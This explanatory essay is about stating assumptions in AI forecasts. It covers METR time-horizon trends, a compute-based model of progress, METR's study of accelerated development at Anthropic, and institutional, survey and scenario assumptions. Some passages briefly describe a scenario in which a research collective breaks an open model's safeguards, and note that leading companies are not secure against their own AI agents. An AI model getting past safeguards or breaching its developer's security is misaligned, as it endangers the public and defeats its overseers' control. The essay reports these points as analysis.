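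The inputs overlap, so it is easy to count the same growth more than once. Money buys chips, and AI speeds up research mainly by helping people find better algorithms. A forecaster who takes the rate of algorithmic progress from 2026, which already includes AI's help, and then multiplies it by AI's contribution has counted that help twice.

### How the choice of period moves the date

In 2026 the best models reached the limit of what METR can measure. METR warns that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster who starts from 16 hours anyway has to assume about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours.

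| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 update, models since 2024 | 10 months |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's view of the current trend, April 2026 | 13.5 months |
| 207 days | Close to the trend for 2019 to 2025 | 23 months |

The shortest and longest of these are 13 months apart, although someone could fairly describe either as the trend in METR's data. Even the same update supports more than one rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At tenfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 110 days and reaches a working month after about a year.

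Measuring growth over a long period gives the forecaster more data but mixes models that companies built in different ways, while a short period may capture the current trend or only a lucky run of releases. METR's first sign of a speed-up in 2024 rested on six models. A forecaster who looks at the data before choosing the year the trend bends can nearly always find a faster recent trend, so anyone who claims the trend has changed needs to give a cause as well as a date.

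Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers such a cause. On three measures of capability, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. But in the same few months, companies both let models use more compute while answering and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Several curves with a steadily rising rate fitted individual measures about as well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise rate.

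The cause of a break also affects how long the faster rate can last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company that uses 1 per cent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold without buying more chips, but a company that already uses 50 per cent can't. The post also expects a limit on compute itself, since continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Other people can check the prediction because it specifies what would end the trend and roughly when.

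A faster rate also need not be constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the last, the trend reaches a working month after 12 months instead of 13.5. Over so few doublings, the choice between a constant and a rising rate matters less than the choice of period, but it would matter much more over ten.

The starting point is uncertain too. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction, and they widen as models come to solve most of the benchmark. If the true horizon is 8 hours when METR measures 16, models reach a horizon of one working month one doubling later, which adds three months at the fastest rate in the table and nearly seven at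 the slowest.

The kind of work matters more than any of this. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates software by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for its mostly software and research tasks. That gap equals between five and seven doublings, or about two years at a doubling time of four months. A forecaster who uses the software trend to predict when AI will do a month of office work on screen must therefore either assume that the gap will close or add about two years.

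Further analysis of the same data cannot settle which period to use. The forecaster can give the date under at least two periods and say which one they prefer and why. If both dates lead to the same decision, the choice of period hardly matters.

### A model of slower compute

So far the growth in the time horizon has been a single number. The model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025 breaks it into compute and algorithms, which makes it possible to ask what happens if compute slows. It has two equations. The first gives the time horizon:

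Y = F(A × C)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Because the model multiplies *A* by *C*, doubling the quality of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the training compute. *F* is the function that turns the product, called effective compute, into a time horizon. The other equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

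dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which *A* rises, and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth of algorithms is proportional to E^λ divided by A^β.

If algorithms improve so fast that A^β outgrows E^λ, that ratio falls and progress slows. If they improve more slowly than that, the ratio rises and progress speeds up. The growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at *λ/β* times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months at recent rates of growth.

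The last step uses the historical record, in which both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can happen only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The model also assumes that training and experiments keep roughly constant shares of a company's research compute. When total research compute grows half as fast, so do training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and therefore the horizon.

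In the paper's appendix, each doubling of effective compute adds about 0.45 doublings to the horizon, and *λ/β* is about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, algorithms gain 1.9 doublings and effective compute gains 3.9. The horizon then gains about 1.8 doublings a year, so it doubles every 6.8 months, which is very close to the historical trend. If compute only doubles each year, these gains halve and the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

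To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues needed AI systems that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained by much the same method. If the model is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute.

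This is decent support, but Whitfill and colleagues don't call it decisive. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened somewhat among the largest models. A straight line would fit several other theories too. The test covers only the first equation and provides no evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute rather than on researchers.

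The projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that compute then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. The slowdown from about 2028 delays the one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50 per cent reliability, and by seven years at 80 per cent.

The delay is longer at 80 per cent because less of the progress happens before the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, the time left to each milestone doubles, so one that was a year away comes a year late and one that was four years away comes four years late. The flattening among the largest models would lengthen the delay further. When Whitfill and colleagues included it in their calculations, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability rose from two years to seven.

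The 2033 date depends on a spending forecast that is now more than a year old. OpenAI can change its plans quickly, so a forecaster using the model today should first replace that forecast with a current one. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web app that turns any path of spending or compute into a path for the horizon. If growth continues to 2030, the delay is shorter than if growth slows in 2028, with every other assumption unchanged.

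The premise most likely to fail is that algorithmic progress depends on compute and not on labour. Under the second equation, a million AI systems doing research would not speed up algorithmic progress. This "precludes the possibility of a software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without needing faster growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues chose the premise because it was plausible and simplified the mathematics, and they acknowledged that it was contestable.

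### What METR found at Anthropic

A year later METR had an unusual opportunity to see whether AI researchers make a difference. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff worked at Anthropic, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of compute and headcount, and data on how employees used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

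The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

That interval covers the statistical uncertainty in one way of analysing the data. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, a range of 1.3 to 3, also draws on interviews and internal records. A forecaster should generally use this range, because it allows for the chance that the measure itself is misleading.

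The estimated acceleration also depends on the period used for comparison. METR's overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in its early years. When METR includes models from all developers, it finds an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

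Applying the 1.9 to the wrong starting rate causes a larger error. Suppose that the time horizon sped up as much as AECI did, which METR has not shown. Dividing the old doubling time of 207 days by 1.9 gives 109 days, and a 16-hour time horizon grows to a working month in 12 months. Dividing the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 by 1.9 gives 47 days, and the same growth takes only five months. The period since 2024 largely overlaps METR's baseline, while the 207-day figure includes earlier years of slower growth, so applying the multiple to 207 days mixes two different periods. Applying it to 89 days matches the periods better but relies heavily on assuming that a benchmark index and a time horizon speed up together.

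The acceleration would have been hard to see from outside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Mythos was released, and otherwise steady progress. The newest points on METR's chart are for models that Anthropic has kept for internal use. A forecaster who fits a trend to public models is therefore assuming that companies don't have much better models internally, and should state that assumption when giving the period the rate is based on.

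METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by working alone. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It calls the split between AI and other causes substantially uncertain, and the staff's own estimates don't settle it, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

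METR also looked for anything likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and found no significant obstacle. METR says its view of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. A forecaster can cite this finding to support assuming that the faster pace lasts through most of 2027, but it is much weaker support for assuming that the pace lasts until 2030.

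The estimate may be too high because AECI relies on well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and progress may have been slower on messier work. Chan and Huamani report this caution from METR in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate may also be too low, since METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that AECI had sometimes understated the growth in practical effects.

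### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether important findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an independent reader might have reached a different conclusion from it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

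Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument has some force, because if METR is right that rapid progress is dangerous, a public warning shouldn't teach every competitor how to achieve it. But Anthropic both decides what is too dangerous to reveal and gains commercially from keeping it secret, so readers can't tell how much of the redaction was needed for safety.

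The redactions affect some growth assumptions more than others. The multiple of 1.9 comes with an interval, a baseline and a named measure. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind the finding about obstacles, as Mowshowitz notes, which makes that finding much harder to check. A forecaster who assumes that nothing will slow Anthropic before November 2027 should therefore state that the assumption depends on METR's reading of evidence Anthropic has kept private.

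Relying on Anthropic's own publications would have been worse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main study, compares the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also says that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Even a careful forecaster who took a growth rate from that report in September would probably have chosen one that was too low, and could not have discovered the mistake from public information.

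### A premise that readers can check

METR's finding conflicts with the premise that Whitfill and colleagues flagged. In their model, progress speeds up only when compute grows faster, but progress at Anthropic sped up by a factor of about 1.9 for reasons other than faster growth in training compute.

Within the model, only faster growth in experimental compute could still explain the acceleration. Algorithms in the second equation depend on experimental compute, and METR's published conclusion about training compute does not cover it. With the same values as before, and again supposing that the horizon sped up as much as AECI, experimental compute would have to grow about 50-fold a year instead of fourfold to explain the whole acceleration. Growth that fast would be extraordinary, and it seems much more likely that research labour, part of which AI now supplies, matters in a way that the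 second equation leaves out.

The paper's appendix adds labour back in, giving researchers a weight of about two-thirds in algorithmic progress and experimental compute the remaining third. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI's staff keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, as it has so far, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when labour is left out. They conclude that including labour makes little difference.

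That conclusion holds for human staff because hiring is slow. If AI makes each researcher more productive every year, the effective workforce could grow much faster than the headcount. The table uses the appendix's values and an invented growth rate of fourfold a year for the effective workforce with AI.

| Growth of compute | Growth of effective workforce | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year | 8.6 months |
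| 2-fold a year | 1.6-fold a year | 15 months |
| 2-fold a year | 4-fold a year | 10 months |

In this example, faster growth in research labour offsets nearly two-thirds of the loss from the slowdown in compute. The one-month horizon would still arrive late, but with a much shorter delay than in the original model. METR's finding gives forecasters good reason to stop treating labour as irrelevant, but it does not establish that a software-only singularity is coming, since Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout and progress could settle at the new rate.

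Readers can trace this only because Whitfill and colleagues stated the premise in their abstract and wrote out the equation that contains it. If they had published only the year 2033, METR's study would have looked like a general reason to expect faster progress, and readers could not have known which part of the forecast to change or by how much. Whitfill has since worked on the missing effect himself. METR's *Notes* describe a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, which he and Tom Cunningham discussed in July 2026. The paper models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become self-sustaining.

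### Is one sentence enough?

Sarma and colleagues state in one sentence of their RAND review that they largely assume the current trajectory of investment, scaling and improvement "will persist". Stating this assumption is better than leaving it out, because it makes the review's dates conditional on continued growth. Their list of possible interruptions covers what might end that growth.

But the sentence gives no rate, period or duration, and "persist" can mean several things. Suppose a company spent $5 billion on compute last year and $10 billion this year. If its spending persists at the same level, it will spend $10 billion three years from now. If it keeps adding $5 billion a year, it will spend $25 billion, and if it keeps doubling, $80 billion. "Improvement" is just as vague, since a reader could project reaching a working month in 10 months or in 23 and claim that either projection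 follows the current trajectory.

The sentence also treats investment, scaling and improvement as rising and falling together, as they do in the compute model. But at Anthropic, improvement sped up while the growth of training compute did not, and a company's spending could also fall while its AI researchers kept getting better. A reader can't tell from the review what forecast would apply in either case. One sentence is therefore enough to show that a forecast is conditional, but not enough to recalculate it when something changes or to judge afterwards whether its assumptions held.

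A fuller version need not be long. Someone using the compute model might write:

> Compute for training and experiments grows fourfold a year until the end of 2029. This is near the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for training compute. We assume that AI gives researchers no more help than it did from 2019 to 2025. In our forecast, the time horizon grows from 16 hours to a working month in 23 months. If compute only doubled each year from now on, perhaps because of a shortage of money, chips or power, that growth would take 46 months.

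A reader who knows about METR's study could go straight to the third sentence, disagree with it and work out a new date.

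## Stating what is assumed about governments, companies and markets

A forecaster who states exactly how fast compute will grow also assumes that lenders, officials and governments will keep allowing that growth. Any of them could stop allowing it even if chips and electricity were still plentiful.

When forecasters write "we assume" about governments, companies or markets, they may mean that they expect the assumption to hold, that they are keeping it fixed for convenience, or that they are excluding the cases in which it fails. Readers often can't tell which one they mean.

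"We expect the present American controls on exports of advanced chips to stay in force until 2028" is a prediction, and it will be wrong if the government lifts them in 2027. A forecaster who writes "We keep the controls as they are" is fixing them in order to study something else, such as spending, without predicting what the government will do, and can repeat the calculation with looser controls. "We leave aside a war that stops chip exports" means that the forecaster gives no date for a world with such a war, however likely the war may be.

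Forecasters need to give evidence for what they expect. They also need to state the value of any assumption they hold fixed and exactly what they exclude, so that readers can tell when the forecast no longer applies.

### A working list

Seven institutional assumptions matter to most forecasts of AI capability or harm. The last column gives example answers for the invented forecast that AI will do month-long software projects by the end of 2028.

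| Assumption about | Question to ask | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate slowdown by companies | Would a leading company slow its training, for how long, and would its rivals follow? | Excluded: a slowdown of more than three months at any leading company |
| Regulation and its enforcement | Which laws could delay training or release, and does anyone enforce them? | Expected: no law delays training by more than a month |
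| War, export controls and chip supply | Can the leading companies still buy the chips they plan to use? | Excluded: a war that stops chip exports. Held fixed: today's export controls |
| Capital markets | Who will pay for the next data centres, and what would make them stop? | Expected: investors pay for fourfold growth in compute |
| Permits and power | Will officials approve sites and grid connections in time? | Held fixed: approval takes as long as it does now |
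| A government's ability to respond | How long after a clear warning would a measure take effect? | Held fixed: no emergency measures before 2029 |
| Safety practice inside companies | Would a company hold back a system that failed its tests, and can it keep thieves out? | Held fixed: companies keep their current safety rules |

An assumption that there will be no deliberate slowdown needs a threshold for what counts as one. A company that stops one training run for two weeks to fix a security fault has deliberately slowed down, but the delay hardly affects a forecast for 2028. If every leading company stops for a year, the forecast date moves back by about a year. A forecaster who writes only "no deliberate slowdown" could later use the two-week pause to excuse a forecast that failed for other reasons. It also matters whether a company delays training or only release, because postponing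 a release doesn't change what AI can do inside the company.

A forecaster has to say which stage of AI development a law affects and how well they expect officials to enforce it. A duty to report serious incidents, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, barely slows training, while a ban on training above a certain amount of compute would stop the largest projects if inspectors could find them.

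War and export controls can both cut off chips, but they affect different companies. A blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from, would hurt every leading AI company. An export control hurts companies in the target country and may leave their rivals with more chips to buy. A forecast of the best AI system anywhere can therefore be less precise about export controls than a forecast of the best Chinese system.

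Investors may withdraw because AI has disappointed them or because a recession has left them short of money. Disappointment, unlike a recession, would be evidence that the technology is improving more slowly than investors had hoped, so a forecaster who assumes disappointment should probably lower their estimate of algorithmic progress as well as spending.

Permit delays can end much faster than physical shortages. A government that wants to move quickly can waive a planning rule within weeks, but no factory can build a large gas turbine in that time. If a forecaster writes only "We assume that power is available", readers can't tell whether the forecast depends on officials granting permits or on factories supplying equipment.

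A story from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers, illustrates why the speed of a government's response matters. A company releases a capable model that anyone can download, with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the safeguards, and uncensored copies spread online. During the first half of 2028 the United States, the European Union and China hastily ban the open publication of very large models, but the ban can't remove the copies people already have. A forecaster who assumed that "governments will regulate open models" would have correctly predicted the ban but badly misjudged the damage.

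Safety practices can affect when AI capabilities arrive as well as how much harm they do. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment", roughly an AI system's judgement and its reliability in doing what people intend, will become the main obstacle to automated coding. The obstacle could be technical, if a system's work is too unreliable for engineers to use, or it could be a company's decision to restrict a working system for fear of what it might do. Anyone who assumes the fastest possible development has excluded such decisions.

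### What a survey asked researchers to assume

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, attached different conditions to different questions. The survey covered 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and its median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

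The researchers also estimated when AI could do each of 39 specific tasks, such as building a payment website. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year, and the researchers had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. The estimates could therefore still be correct even if every company refused to build systems for these tasks.

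Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when forecasting machines that outperform people at every task. An earlier survey, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used the same wording and required respondents to make this assumption before choosing a year between 2012 and 5000. Reusing the wording helps researchers compare surveys, but it also preserves the ambiguity.

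A world war would clearly count as a major negative disruption, but a treaty limiting the training of large AI systems is a less clear case. Most science would continue under such a treaty, and a respondent who favoured it might not call it negative. One respondent could therefore assume no such treaty while another allowed for one, and the survey would combine their answers into a single date.

Including such a condition makes sense because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. An expert in training models may know little about the chance of a war over Taiwan, and the condition lets them answer without guessing at it. Someone else then has to estimate that chance before an official can use the date.

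Respondents received this instruction only with the question about tasks, not with the one about the full automation of labour. This might help to explain the 69-year gap between the two medians, which is surprising because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have expected major disruption but allowed for it only in the question without the instruction.

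A rough calculation suggests how much disruption this would take. Suppose that, without disruption, the researchers would put the chance of such machines at 50 per cent by 2047 and 80 per cent by 2116. To move the median to 2116, they would have to expect a 37.5 per cent chance of a disruption that ended AI research for good, since 62.5 per cent of 80 is 50. This is possible, but very gloomy for the typical AI researcher, so disruption probably explains only part of the gap.

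The order and wording of the questions are other likely causes. Respondents considered several specific jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, before the question about all labour, and this may have reminded them of the difficulties. Small changes of wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents estimated the chance that machines would outperform people by certain years, while others estimated the years by which that chance would reach certain levels. The time to a 50 per cent chance was 34 years with one wording and 17 with the other.

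The survey can't separate these explanations. It could have done so by asking a random half of respondents, before the labour question, to assume no disruption, since it already used random groups to test other wordings. The difference between the two groups' answers would estimate how much delay respondents expect from disruption. Forecasters who run their own surveys can use this design.

Respondents may misunderstand even a carefully worded question. Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much funding, or half as much of another input. Many more people than they expected answered that the cut would have made no difference or that there would have been no progress. The researchers suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. Imagining a different world is harder than giving a date, so a forecaster who asks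 experts to do it should check that the answers make sense.

### "All things considered", with a condition attached

In an August 2026 post, the AI Futures Project set the condition that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. The post also includes a chart of when each of the project's three forecasters expects an Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
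|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and colleagues call these forecasts "all-things-considered", meaning that each forecaster starts with the output of the group's model and adjusts it for things the model may have missed. Most readers would take the label more broadly, to include wars, laws and pauses. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60 per cent. None of the adjustments they describe is for a decision to slow AI development.

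The difference could easily affect a decision. Suppose an official accepts Halstead's 60 per cent but thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent an Automated Coder by January 2030. The official's own estimate should then be 45 per cent, which makes the event less likely than not.

The condition also changes how readers should interpret the late dates. Lifland gives a 10 per cent chance that an Automated Coder will not arrive until after October 2070. Because the forecast sets aside war and a lasting ban, that 10 per cent should represent doubt about the technology and about the forecast itself. In an unconditional forecast, much of it might reflect the possibility of war or a ban. Readers who want to allow for war have to account for it separately.

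The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" is also imprecise. Taken literally, it would require governments and investors to spend every pound they could on AI, which nobody expects. The forecasters seem instead to predict how much investors will spend, while excluding government action to slow AI. In the AI Futures Project's post, Halstead mentions that he now expects more capital spending on AI than he did in December, and one of the group's methods can allow for slower growth in data centres.

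A stock market crash seems to violate the condition because it would be a slowdown with no technical cause, but a forecaster who predicts spending should already have allowed for some chance of one. The group could fix this with a sentence such as "We forecast investment, including the chance of a crash, and exclude only decisions by companies or governments to slow down." The label on the chart could be "adjusted for errors in our model, assuming no deliberate slowdown".

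### Assumptions that had failed by 2026

Institutional assumptions can fail soon after a forecast is made, though forecasters sometimes treat them as a formality. Two sets of scenarios from April 2025 contain assumptions about governments and investors that failed within a year and a half.

In a chapter on mid-2026 called "China Wakes Up", *AI 2027* assumes that the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. Reviewing the scenario in August 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded that this had probably not happened, but noted that its authors are not experts on China. It also listed its prediction of public attention to AI as its largest numerical error, although it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

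The scenario assumed that its leading company had improved its security enough to keep out major criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic deserves a rating for that level of security, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. The assumption failed in a way that the rating system does not cover, because the system classifies human attackers.

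The technical predictions were more accurate. The group estimates that AI progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the scenario, and the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was close to what happened. This is a small sample, and the group graded its own predictions. But the result is plausible, because forecasters have many data points for an AI trend and almost none for a decision by the Chinese leadership.

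Kokotajlo uses the comparison to adjust his dates. If progress continues at 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. That calculation leaves out the mistake about China, which probably has little effect on the date. The mistake matters more for assessing the danger, because the American company in the story takes risks partly to stay ahead of a Chinese rival that has its government's full support. In reality, the Chinese rival is still close, about seven months behind on one index of capability. Anyone updating the scenario therefore has to decide how much of the pressure to race comes from the rival and how much from the government behind it.

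The other set is the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, which the think tank built by first choosing 25 factors that could affect AI's future. Each scenario comes with a section of baseline assumptions, which makes them easier to check than most stories. For "Plateau", in which AI progress stalls, the list has four:

- More compute brings little improvement once models have used up the good data on the internet.
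- AI agents struggle with complex tasks.
- Businesses adopt AI slowly.
- Private funding for huge new training facilities dries up, because of political tension, economic uncertainty and disappointing results.

The last of these four assumptions looks wrong so far. In "Plateau", disappointed investors pull back, so companies find it harder to pay for large data centres by early 2026 and face a general shortage of investment by the end of that year. But Todd estimates that revenue growth at the leading AI companies sped up in 2025 and again in early 2026. Although the Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios to be plausible and thought-provoking rather than likely, an official who still uses "Plateau" to plan for 2027 should take this evidence into account.

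The list of assumptions doesn't show how much each one matters. By late 2026 in the story, companies can't train larger models because they lack both data and money. Either shortage might have been enough alone. If the data shortage would have stopped progress anyway, the scenario could still happen with generous investors, but if the money shortage was essential, it probably couldn't. An author can resolve this by adding a sentence for each assumption that states what would change in the story without it.

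One ending of "Plateau" also contradicts some of the scenario's assumptions. A last, very large training run succeeds, and AI agents become reliable over long tasks. This is the ending in which the open model's safeguards fail. A scenario can branch, but the author should repeat the list of assumptions at the branch and cross out those that no longer hold. Otherwise a reader could cite a wave of automated hacking as the result of a world where AI agents never became reliable.

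### Economic growth without wars

Economists who project incomes to the end of the century must make similar assumptions, which they can compare with a long record of wars and coups. Climate researchers rely on these projections to estimate how well countries will cope with a warmer world. Many of these researchers use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about how societies might develop, to which modelling teams have added figures for population, education and economic growth.

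Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, found that nearly all the growth projections assume that poor countries will catch up with rich ones and that nothing will seriously interrupt their growth. This is true even of "regional rivalry", one of the two gloomiest storylines, which features slow technological development and little improvement in education. In the OECD's projections for it, the world's 12 poorest countries grow by an average of 3.2 per cent a year until 2100, compared with 0.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2013.

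An income of $800 in 2013 becomes about $12,400 by 2100 at 3.2 per cent a year, and about $870 at 0.1 per cent. Countries that have had the most frequent downturns also tend to have the fastest projected growth, because they start out the poorest and have the most catching up to do. In the OECD's version of this storyline, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe and Guinea have the three highest growth rates.

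Buhaug and Vestby point out that the pathways' storylines cover war, weak government and dependence on natural resources, but the modellers left these out of the growth equations. The growth projections are therefore inconsistent with the storylines. An AI forecaster makes the same mistake by writing several pages about an arms race and then taking a date from a model that includes no government action.

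Leaving out wars does little harm when the pathways are used to project greenhouse gas emissions, because large economies produce most emissions and the growth model fits these economies well. But estimating how much poor countries will suffer from climate change requires good projections for the countries where the model does worst. Similarly, someone predicting when AI will be able to break into a hospital's computers can ignore how well hospitals in poor countries maintain theirs, but someone predicting the number of deaths has to take it into account.

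Buhaug and Vestby accept that some disruptions are impossible to foresee. No one can say which country will have a coup in 2060, but forecasters can estimate how often such disruptions happen. Conflict, undemocratic government and heavy reliance on raw material exports have all been associated with more years of falling income, so a modeller can use them to estimate each country's risk without predicting any particular war.

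In *The 'conflict trap' reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023) simulated armed conflict and economic growth together, because war makes countries poorer and poverty makes war more likely. In a summary of the results, *Bias in Economic Models Ignores the Impact of War in Poor Nations*, Hegre, Petrova and colleagues (2023) report that allowing for conflict lowers expected national income in 2100 by 25 per cent on average, and by 50 to 70 per cent for Afghanistan, Niger, Yemen and the Philippines.

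AI forecasters can copy this method but would find it harder to match its precision. Researchers have decades of data on civil wars in many countries, but there have been few attempts to limit AI development and no blockade of advanced chips, so any estimate of how often such things happen will rely heavily on judgement. It still makes sense to simulate the pace of AI and the chance of a slowdown together, because each affects the other. Very rapid progress would probably alarm more voters and officials, so a deliberate slowdown is most likely in the scenarios where an Automated Coder would otherwise arrive earliest.

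A forecast that gives a wider range still needs to state its assumptions about institutions. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) estimated growth to 2100 using both expert forecasts and a statistical method, and both gave much more uncertainty than studies of climate damage had assumed. That was an improvement, but experts can give a wide range while picturing only good and bad decades of ordinary economic life. A forecaster who collects such ranges should ask the experts whether they considered a major war or the collapse of a state.

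### What a single risk figure hides

A forecast of harm depends even more on what people do in response. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about one in six. By this he means human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future potential. He put the chance from AI alone at about one in ten.

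Ord said these figures already allow for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow. They would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, with no more concern or money than today. He compared humanity's situation to heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun (a one in three risk if it has six chambers), and said he expected people to remove one bullet before pulling the trigger.

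Without this explanation, a campaigner might quote the figure as a one in six chance "if we carry on as we are", which is roughly half the risk Ord had in mind for that case. A sceptic might say that the real risk must be lower because people will surely respond, when the figure already allows for that response.

Two forecasters can also give the same overall figure but disagree greatly about whether action is worthwhile. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk of a catastrophe at 17 per cent.

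| | Risk without a serious response | Risk with one | Chance of a serious response | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 33% | 5% | 58% | 17% |
| Ben | 18% | 5% | 10% | 17% |

Anna thinks a serious response would lower the risk by 28 percentage points, while Ben thinks it would do so by 13. If a new agency made such a response 10 percentage points more likely, it would reduce the risk by 2.8 points in Anna's view and by 1.3 in Ben's. An official deciding whether to fund the agency could not work out either reduction from their shared figure of 17 per cent.

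The paired figures in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey would fill only the first two of this table's four columns. A forecaster who publishes all four figures gives readers both the overall risk and the effect of acting. If there is room for only one number, it should come with a phrase such as "allowing for the response we expect" or "if nobody does more than today".

### Forecasts that change their own conditions

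Ord published his estimate hoping it would persuade people to reduce the risk. Other forecasts can affect the politics they describe whether or not their authors want them to. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent and can make regulation seem more urgent, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make people complacent.

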